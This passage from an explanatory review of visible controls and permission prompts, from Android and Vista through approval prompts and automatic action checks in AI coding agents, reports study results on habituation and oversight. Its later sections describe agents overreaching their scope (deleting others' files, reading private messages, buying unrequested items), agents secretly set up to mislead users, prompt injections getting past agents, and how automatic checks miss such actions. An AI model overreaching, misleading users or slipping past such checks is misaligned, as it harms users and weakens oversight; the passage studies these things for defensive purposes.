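People found being able to move a forecast by two places almost as attractive as being able to move it by ten, although two places is small compared with an average error of 17.5. They also did not use all the freedom they had, changing forecasts by 1.3 places on average when the limit was two and by 5 when it was ten. They apparently wanted some control but cared much less about how much they had.

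The extra use left people better off, unlike the extra disclosure in the privacy experiments. Participants who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses because more of them relied on the model, which forecast better than they did. They also knew the model's average error before they chose, so the control did not work by hiding the risk.

The adjustments themselves contributed little. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, saw how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 places for people who adjusted the model by up to ten places and 18.2 for people who left it alone, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 20.3 for people who could change the model without limit and 24.5 for people who used only their own judgement. People had picked these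 methods themselves, but the researchers had randomly decided who was offered limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes did better.

Control also affected how much people later delegated. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% then chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. Part of this gap may exist because the second group had made no forecasts of their own and had not seen how badly they would have done. But the result suggests that letting people adjust a model can make them more willing to use it without adjustments later. In this task that was a good decision, because the model forecast better than they did.

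### What carries over to agents

The forecasting result depends on a comparison that users of an agent often cannot make. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants how large the model's errors were, and any mistake cost at most a few dollars. A person who hands email or payments to an agent seldom knows its error rate, and one mistake can do harm that far outweighs the value of the task. Greater willingness to delegate helped participants in the forecasting study, but it may not help users of agents.

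The privacy experiments' distinction between controlling the release of information and controlling its use also applies when a user connects an account to an agent. Someone who lets an agent read an inbox has clearly decided to grant access, but that decision doesn't control what the agent does with the messages or what happens if an attacker hides instructions in one of them. A screen with a separate switch for each account offers the same kind of detailed choice as a box for each question, and it could also make users feel safe about what happens after access. No experiment described here tests this with agents.

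In one respect, an override should be more useful for an agent than for a forecast. Participants knew only the same nine facts about the students as the model did. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve accuracy when a person knows something important that the model does not. Users of agents often have such knowledge, such as which of two people named Anna should receive the email or what they are willing to pay for a flight. They are less likely to spot a fault in code that they could not have written. An override is therefore most useful when the mistake concerns the user's own intentions.

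The timing of the override also matters more for agents. A forecaster could change every number before it counted, and a student could leave a box unticked before anyone saw the answer, but an agent may act before the user notices anything wrong. Users could have quickly undone most of Operator's errors in OpenAI's test, so a visible undo control would have been useful there. Only a check before the action, by the user or in the background, could have prevented the harm from the rest.

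## Permission prompts on phones and computers

A permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action or one kind of access, such as reading a phone's contacts. It comes before the action, so it can prevent harm that an undo button could not repair. Researchers have measured what people click on these prompts, what they understand, and in a few cases how software makers respond. They have much less evidence on whether prompts make people use a product more.

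### From request to stored answer

In a permission prompt, a program requests access, the system interrupts the user, the user reads or skips the message, and the system stores the answer. Early versions of Android, Google's phone operating system, had problems at every step.

The developer of an Android app chose which of 134 permissions to request. The phone showed these requests just before installation, when the user had not yet seen how the app used the permissions. The user could accept all of them or not install the app. Google showed the requests at that point because it expected people to start clicking "OK" on everything if prompts appeared more often.

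Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether users read the list of permissions an app requests. They surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without mentioning security beforehand. Of the 24 laboratory participants they could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew the list existed, and ten had never noticed it. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked the last time they installed an app, close to the four in 24 in the laboratory.

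Few people who read the list could have used it well. Survey participants answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The scoring was strict, since most questions had more than one correct choice, and about half of the answers included at least one of them. Some of the mistakes came from the list's design. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls.

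The researchers also asked the 25 laboratory participants whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Of the four participants whose apps could do this, three said the app couldn't. To be sure that an app can't do something, a user has to know which permission would allow it, and hardly anyone knows the full list of permissions.

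Only two of the 25 laboratory participants paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had ever cancelled an installation because of them. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had turned down an app over its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could give details of a time they had done so. Users who check permissions may still help others, because 24% of the laboratory participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news reports.

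A person who lets an app use the phone's location to find a restaurant has answered for one situation, but the system may apply that answer to many others. This is easy to overlook because the user sees nothing when it happens. On Android, an app that already holds one permission can also gain related ones through an update without a new prompt. Asking again each time would avoid this, but people would see far more prompts.

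### How people learn to click "yes"

Some users of early Android showed signs of habituation. Three participants in the Android study said they had stopped looking at permissions. One had worried about apps that asked for her location, but so many did that she stopped caring. At the time, Android showed permission warnings for about 90% of apps.

People can carry habits from one kind of message to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent request, with different wording and buttons, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Fewer people agreed when the request was polite or when the buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary. People agreed more often the more the request looked like a software licence agreement, the long legal text that most users accept unread to install a program. Users of a privacy tool presumably care more than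 most people about such requests, so the habit is probably at least as strong among others.

Brain imaging suggests that the decline starts almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

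A longer study by some of the same researchers, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while they looked at warnings, half of which kept the same appearance. Attention fell within each day and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week. Because viewing 260 images a day in a scanner is unlike ordinary computer use, the researchers also ran a field experiment.

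Researchers told 102 students that their study was about how people rank apps, and asked them to install and rank three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. The apps came from a store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed the app's permissions. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as permission to delete their photos, and had been told they could lose course credit if they ignored the rule too often. On average, they saw fewer than five warnings a day, and about a third of these included a forbidden permission.

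In the group whose warnings always looked the same, students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission at first and 55% after three weeks. In the group whose warnings changed in appearance, the share fell only from 87% to 76%. Some of the decline may have come from students learning that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. But both groups had that experience, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

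The figures show how reassurance can outlast protection. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a task has a 3% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, and that a prompt is the only protection. If the user catches a share h of the harmful cases, the remaining chance of harm is

p = 0.03 × (1 − h).

At h = 0.87, p is about 0.4% and the expected loss is $3.90. At h = 0.55, p is 1.35% and the expected loss is $13.50, more than three times as much. The prompt looks the same in the third week as in the first, so a user who hasn't noticed that their attention has dropped has no reason to raise p̂.

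### Warnings that people heed

Prompts do not always fail this badly. *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, reports what people did after more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. The warnings filled the page and advised the user to leave. Two of the three kinds appeared when a site was on Google's list of phishing and malware sites. The third appeared when a site's certificate failed the browser's check, for instance because it had expired.

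| Warning | Continued anyway, Firefox | Continued anyway, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People turned back at least three-quarters of the time when the browser warned of malicious software or phishing. Firefox users turned back at two-thirds of certificate warnings, but Chrome users did so far less often. The data come from people who had agreed to share usage statistics, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that such people are more willing than most to click through warnings. If so, users overall clicked through less often than these data show.

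People probably ignored some kinds of warning more than others partly because they saw them more often. Over about five weeks, copies of Chrome that showed a given kind of warning showed an average of 3.7 certificate warnings, 2.8 malware warnings or 1.9 phishing warnings. People ignored certificate warnings at the highest rate, then malware warnings, then phishing warnings. There was a similar pattern among the certificate warnings. The most common one, for a certificate from an authority the browser did not trust, made up 56% of these warnings, and people clicked through 82% of them. They clicked through only 57% of the less common warnings about expired certificates, and took longer to do it.

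People may also have been right to ignore the common warnings. According to earlier research that Akhawe and Felt cite, 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false warning because of setup mistakes. Google's list of dangerous sites, by contrast, was almost never wrong. People learn to ignore a warning that is usually false, even if they see it only occasionally. The data cannot separate this effect from the effect of how often people see a warning.

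The wording affected people's responses when it was specific and easy to see. Chrome named the certificate problem in the main text of its warning, and responses differed by 24 percentage points depending on the problem. Firefox named the problem only in a second message, which appeared after the user had started to bypass the first, and the type of problem made little difference there. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button, which offered more detail, on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

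All these warnings also had a button that took the user away from the page. Leaving one page is usually a minor inconvenience, whereas refusing an early Android app's permissions meant going without the app. Since every warning had the button, its presence cannot explain why some browser warnings did better than others, but its prominence may matter. Google later tested a certificate warning whose design steered people visually towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The new version was also meant to help people understand the danger, but it did not succeed. People can therefore act safely on a warning they do not understand if the safe choice is obvious and easy.

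Making the unsafe choice slower had less effect. People bypassed Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they first see the warning, and that an extra click rarely changes their minds.

The 37-point gap between the rates at which Chrome and Firefox users ignored certificate warnings is partly an artefact of how the browsers worked. Chrome completely blocked some important sites with faulty certificates, so its users could not choose to turn back from them, which could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. Someone who left one faulty site and visited another nine times would have ignored 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome's repeated warnings may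 also have led its users to pay less attention to each one.

### When prompts change the software

Microsoft's experience with Windows Vista suggests that a prompt can make software safer even when most users approve it without thinking. Before Vista, most home computers gave every program, including malware, the power to change the whole system, and many programs relied on that power. Vista introduced User Account Control, which ran programs with limited powers by default. When a program needed more, Windows asked the user for approval on a protected screen where other software could not fake the answer.

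Users disliked the permission prompts in Windows Vista. One complained about constantly having to confirm orders they had just given the computer. Ben Fathi, Microsoft's vice president for core Windows development, published figures on the prompts in *User Account Control*, a blog post written during work on Windows 7. In the first months after Vista's release, users saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions (a session ended when they logged off, or after 24 hours). The prompts came from 775,312 different programs and tasks.

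By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts had fallen 78% to 168,149, and the share of sessions with a prompt had fallen from 50% to 33%. Fathi credits software makers, who had updated their programs to no longer need full control of the computer. Prompts at every launch annoyed a developer's customers, and the developer could prevent them by making the program request less access. The "Not secure" label put similar pressure on website owners.

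This change protected people who never read a prompt, because a program with limited powers can do less damage if it has a fault or an attacker takes it over. In the adoption rule, the developers' work lowered p, and it lowered c because users had fewer prompts to answer.

The figures come only from customers who agreed to send Microsoft data, and there was no comparison group. Fathi notes that people install software and change settings most often when a computer is new, so some of the fall in sessions with prompts would have happened anyway. Microsoft also did not report whether infections fell. The number of programs dropped enough that rewritten software is a likely cause of much of the decline, but it is uncertain how much of the decline the prompts caused.

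Microsoft was slower to adapt than other software companies. Windows components accounted for about 40% of all prompts. They made up 17 of the 50 programs that prompted most often when Vista came out and 29 after Vista's first major update, partly because other companies had fixed their programs.

Home users with full control of their computers approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit. The approval rate alone does not prove this, because most prompts come from programs that people meant to run, and a careful user would approve those too. A Microsoft laboratory test is better evidence. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen a prompt, compared with 83% when the prompts were redesigned.

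Some expert users had turned the feature off and so lost its protection. For Windows 7, Microsoft chose a default that prompted users when programs tried to change the computer, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. This reduced the number of prompts but removed the check on one kind of change.

### Did prompts increase use?

Microsoft's figures do not show whether User Account Control made people more or less likely to choose Vista. The browser study measured whether people continued to a page, not whether the warnings led them to use the browser more. The habituation experiments did not measure adoption either, so any effect of these prompts on uptake is a guess.

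Starting with Android 6.0 (2015), apps had to request each kind of sensitive access separately while people were using them, and users could refuse and still keep the app. In *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and asked them about their choices immediately after they made them. Participants accepted 84% of requests. Refusal rates ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone, and depended largely on whether people expected the app to need the access.

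Participants were comfortable with about 90% of the permissions they granted, so they were not simply approving prompts automatically. But the surveys may have made them think harder than usual. *Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox*, a 2026 study in the *Journal of Consumer Affairs*, tracked permission requests from 15 popular apps on Chinese users' phones for two weeks. Users' stated privacy concerns did not predict their choices.

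Developers had three years to move their apps to the new system. Until they did, their apps could keep requesting all permissions at once. *Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2019) examines when apps switched. According to a summary by the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, the apps that delayed got more negative reviews once they switched, fell in the store's rankings, and had fewer downloads.

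This result concerns adoption, but it does not show that prompts increase it. The apps chose when to switch, and those that delayed may have differed in other ways that users disliked. The comparison is also between apps that adopted the prompts early and apps that adopted them late, rather than between apps with and without prompts. The result is more consistent with a penalty for apps that request unnecessary data, which would be good for users even if total downloads fell.

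Most users in the early data refused Apple's tracking prompt, a very different response from the one Android's drew. Like the browser warnings that worked, Apple's prompt contains one specific question. The user also loses almost nothing by refusing, because Apple does not let apps withhold features from people who say no. An app works just as well without tracking, whereas a map is much less useful without the phone's location.

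Those refusals show that people used the control, but not that it led them to install more apps or choose an iPhone. Apple turned the prompt on for everyone who installed the update, so there was no randomly chosen group without it. Bian and colleagues found that iPhone downloads fell, but their result doesn't separate any effect of the prompt from that of the privacy labels.

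## Approval prompts in AI agents

Phone apps mostly ask once for each kind of access. An AI agent may ask about every action, and people who use one to write software face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They could therefore become habituated within an afternoon, whereas the students in the phone experiment took weeks. An agent's maker can also have a second AI model approve or block each action in the user's place, which lets researchers compare what people catch with what an automatic check catches.

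### Three ways to approve an action

In the simplest design, the agent asks the user about each action. Anthropic calls this manual mode in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in this mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A command is a line of text that tells the computer to do something, such as delete a folder or start a program.

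Standing rules let the user decide in advance about a whole class of actions, for example by never letting the agent delete anything. Many products also offer an "ask" setting, which prompts the user each time. Rules therefore save effort only when the user allows or forbids something outright.

Claude's auto mode and a setting in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, use an automatic check that removes most approval prompts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that handles approvals in place of the user when Codex needs to act outside its sandbox. This control runs mostly in the background.

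Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents with 21 research proposals for letting users set permissions. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on an automatic reviewer that users could hardly inspect or control. The proposals tried to reduce the user's effort, to define rules precisely, or to enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement, but none fully achieved all three.

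### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes which of the agent's proposed actions go ahead without a check. These include reading and searching files, anything the user has specifically allowed, and edits to files inside the current project, which programmers can usually review and reverse. Auto mode ignores the user's broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

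Everything else goes to a fast filter, an AI model that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. The second step also lets more harmful actions through. In 52 real cases where the agent had overreached, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%.

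When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's reviewer also gives reasons. OpenAI found that in its own offices, Codex reached an acceptable solution in more than half of the cases where an action was blocked.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence approval, and hostile text in a file doesn't reach the check. The drawback is that the check may lack relevant facts, such as who owns a job that a command cancels by number.

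Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. For these users, a background control has largely replaced visible approval prompts.

### What people caught and what the check caught

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

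Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Neither the testers nor the check stopped the other 110.

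The earlier task had a 3% chance of a $1,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $30. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful cases reduces that to about $26, and one who catches 89% reduces it to about $3. A user who is reassured by the prompts in manual mode would be relying on the weaker protection.

The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can explain that fall, but not why five in six testers missed the command even at the start. The students in the phone experiment did far better at first, but they had been told what to refuse and had a reason to comply. The testers had no such instructions, and their own files were not at risk. Most agent users also have no list of forbidden commands, but their own files are at risk, so they may pay more attention than the testers did.

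Anthropic ran this test on its own product and chose plainly dangerous commands. It did not measure how often the testers or the automatic check would have stopped harmless commands in the same sessions, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

#### Approval rates

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. A high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness, either here or with Microsoft's prompts in Windows Vista.

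Anthropic contrasts this with the plans Claude presents before starting a job, which users reject 39% of the time. People clearly read some of what the agent shows them. A plan describes the whole job and appears when the user is deciding what should happen. But users may reject many plans only because they want something done differently, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of decision.

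### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

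This comparison provides evidence about actual harm, which most studies of visible controls lack, but it has two weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and manual sessions may have involved riskier work because Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in about 0.6 and 0.7 sessions per 1,000, respectively, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. If the flagging rates were equal, the advantage would be real. It could be larger than it looks, because the agent works for longer without interruption in auto mode and probably takes more actions per session.

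### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to tidy up some work is not permission to overwrite its history. The company wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

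Outside researchers have focused on this weakness by giving agents vague requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that left unclear which files, jobs or services the agent could touch. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran the same requests through newer versions of three products.

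| Test of auto mode | Cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Out-of-scope actions on vague requests | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | 24 out-of-scope actions on vague requests | 54% |

In the April test, more than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the check because they were edits inside the project. Of the actions it examined, the check missed 70% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of task and do not consider the results contradictory.

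The November result rests on only 24 actions. The check missed 13 of them in the original run, then 10 and 16 when Yang and colleagues repeated the test. Auto mode was not unusually weak, since the equivalent checks missed 93% of out-of-scope actions by Codex and 80% by Qwen Code, another agent for programmers.

In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting files that belonged to someone else, and the check approved the action. The researchers counted this as a miss because their answer key allowed only the user's own files. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The check could not have applied these rules, but breaking them could still harm people such as the owner of the deleted files.

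Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating what the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, auto mode's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The sentences came from the researchers' answer key, so they were complete and correct, which an ordinary user's might not be. Still, writing a sentence once takes much less effort than answering a prompt at every step, and it improved both the agents' actions and auto mode's decisions.

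In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured harm rather than misses. On 682 programming tasks that each contained a hazard, harm occurred in 19.7% without any approval step and in 14.8% with auto mode. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the check and a third company's model as the agent, so the 14.8% figure describes the design more than Anthropic's product.

The automatic check can matter more when the agent is more vulnerable to prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19% of prompt injections succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model running in Codex with full access, and 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's reviewer switched on. Against Anthropic's latest models, an average of 0.09% succeeded with no check and none of 720 succeeded in auto mode, so the check had almost nothing left to prevent. The attacks were optimised against an older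 Claude model, which may have affected the comparison between companies.

### When people without software backgrounds decide

Few people who use an agent for email and shopping could evaluate a programmer's command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and travel paperwork. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

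One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an automatic check let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. Members of the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when the agent asked | Overreach stopped in the end |
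|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for each action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| An automatic check, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who had written their own rules were the least protected. After adjustment, the share of overreach they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved each action (confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point gap between them and the group with the automatic check was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

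The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most overreaching actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of these. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every proposed use of private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate action there, but 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, so "ask" was a reasonable choice, but it protected them only if they then made good decisions.

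It is unclear why this group approved more. People who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so the 67% partly reflects which people still saw them. But that does not explain the last column, which also counts actions the rules stopped automatically. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already made the main decisions, much as the students with a box for each question disclosed more. Yan's experiment did not test this explanation.

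Some of the overreach was mild enough that a user might have welcomed it. For example, 88% of those who approved each action agreed to let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, and the order of the groups stays the same. Yan also added people to the group with rules after the initial random assignment. The gap was slightly larger in the original random sample, which had only 16 people in that group.

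Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control. People with their own rules were no more willing to use the agent than the others, as far as the study could detect. The rules, a more elaborate visible control, cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but they gave less protection and did not reliably save time once setup time was included.

### Why the two studies differ

In Yan's study, people who reviewed each action refused 60% of the overreaching actions, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only 14% of the dangerous commands. Yan's group with an automatic check did slightly worse than the group without one. These results don't show that human approval works better than automatic blocking, because Yan's check could only allow an action or pass it to the user. It passed on all seven overreaching actions, so protection still depended on the person. In Anthropic's study,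 the check itself blocked the command.

Yan's check passed ten actions on for approval. Blocking all ten would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. A check that makes the final decision can protect people who would have clicked "Allow", but its mistakes then get in the way of the task. Auto mode's 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks on Anthropic's own traffic therefore matters, as does the much higher rate in the tests with vague requests.

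Yan's participants also read a plain description that included the recipient, the data or the amount of money, while Anthropic's testers read a command. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants had reason to expect that some requests should be refused, whereas Anthropic planted only one dangerous command in each session. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about what an agent should be allowed to do, and they faced at most 18 prompts. These conditions made it easier to stay attentive, so their 40% approval rate may be closer to the best that prompts can achieve than to what happens after a month of use.

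The harms also differed in severity. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, but a tester who approves a clearly dangerous command almost certainly either did not read it or did not understand it. Across the studies, people shown approval prompts allowed much of what the user never requested.

### Alerts that help some people and reassure others

Unlike an approval prompt, which asks for permission, an alert warns that something may be wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied alerts with 303 people who used agents for tasks such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or booking a trip. The researchers secretly set up each agent to mislead its user. They showed each participant one of three safeguards: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies, or an alert that interrupted the work when the output was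 suspicious and stayed until the user acknowledged it.

Only 8.6% of people who saw just the opening notice noticed anything unusual, compared with 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. The difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance. The group sizes are also uncertain, since the description of the design gives 101, 103 and 99 people, while the results give 183, 60 and 60.

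Participants counted as having noticed a problem even if they answered "unsure" when asked whether anything seemed odd. The share who correctly described what had gone wrong appears to be only 2.7% with the opening notice and 17.2% with the interrupting alert, although the paper labels both figures inconsistently. Even with the best of the three safeguards, most people finished the task without noticing that the agent had misled them.

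Alerts worked best when users could easily check the result. In the cover letter task, the share of users who noticed a problem rose from 6% with the opening notice to 40% with the interrupting alert. In the travel task, which required comparing several details of each option, the share rose only from 8% to 15%.

Participants who had not noticed a problem often said they trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". In the group with interrupting alerts, those who had not noticed a problem also found the system more pleasant than those who had. This is overtrust, because the safeguard lowered the perceived risk for people who missed the problem but did not prevent the harm.

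Every group had a safeguard, so the study cannot show how much of the extra trust came from the alerts rather than from using an agent that seemed to work well, or whether the opening notice had any effect. Only 24% of those who received the notice remembered seeing it.

### Prompts that show consequences

One problem with approval prompts is that they can show a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 31 of them the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. Even a short command can be unclear. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

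Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested better prompts on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. Someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse, because the recipient is right and the file name looks harmless. But the agent built the file from the full invoice records, which the user wanted to keep private.

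Each volunteer saw one of four designs. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
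| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last design put the user's original instruction at the top, stated that the attachment came from the raw invoice records and would go to the auditor, and left the judgement to the reader. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted improvement over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Neither design had an advantage over the other when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

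Better prompts also took twice as long to answer as the short description, which raises c in the adoption rule. At 17 extra seconds each, 50 prompts would add about 14 minutes. If 10 in 1,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, those shown the consequence prompt would stop about three more harmful actions than those shown the short one and wrongly refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. People who rarely met a harmful request would probably refuse less often, but they might also miss more harmful ones. Detailed prompts therefore make most sense for the few actions that an automatic check cannot settle. In a separate simulation without people, the system behind the prompts blocked harmful actions itself, and the share of attacked runs that ended in harm fell from 43% to 5% for one agent.

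An automatic check also works better when it is based on a command's effects. The same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command refers to. Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, records what changed, and shows the record to an AI approver. If the approver rejects the changes, the system restores the project to its earlier state.

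Wu and colleagues tested the system on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode, again run with an OpenAI model, and in 7.8% with the new system. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. The new system's approver blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins when it had the record, but 61.8% without it, because it could not tell them from the dangerous tasks. Wu and colleagues did not show the record to human reviewers, but most people would probably find a list of deleted files easier to judge than the command that deleted them.

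An agent cannot rehearse an email or a payment this way, because the harm happens as soon as it is sent. The prompt has to describe the expected consequences instead. It could show who will receive the message, what the attachment contains, how much money will leave the account and whether the user can get it back. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, also recommends showing whether an action is reversible.

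A prediction can be wrong, and a clear, confident summary may be harder to doubt than a raw command. Hossain and colleagues therefore linked each statement in their prompt to the recorded steps behind it and marked where evidence was missing. They recommend testing whether people notice when the summary is false.

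## How people choose agents and their safety settings

Better prompts help people catch harmful actions, but advisers recommend visible controls mainly because they expect the controls to increase adoption. *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology*, Wharton Human-AI Research's summary of a webinar on the Wharton guide to agent adoption, recommends agents that check in with the user at important decisions, but it cites no trial that measured uptake. The available evidence comes from surveys, existing users' choices of settings, and a few small experiments.

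### What people ask for in surveys

Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* surveyed 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. It found that 77% wanted human approval before an agent acts, and 78% said a "Verified AI Agent" feature would increase their trust. Sumsub, which commissioned the survey, sells identity verification, so it had an interest in the 78% result. That result also measures trust rather than use.

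Radial, a logistics company that handles online orders, found similar preferences in two surveys of 1,000 people each. According to CXM (2026), 34% would let an agent act only with their approval at each step, 23% wanted only suggestions, and 21% did not want AI to act for them at all.

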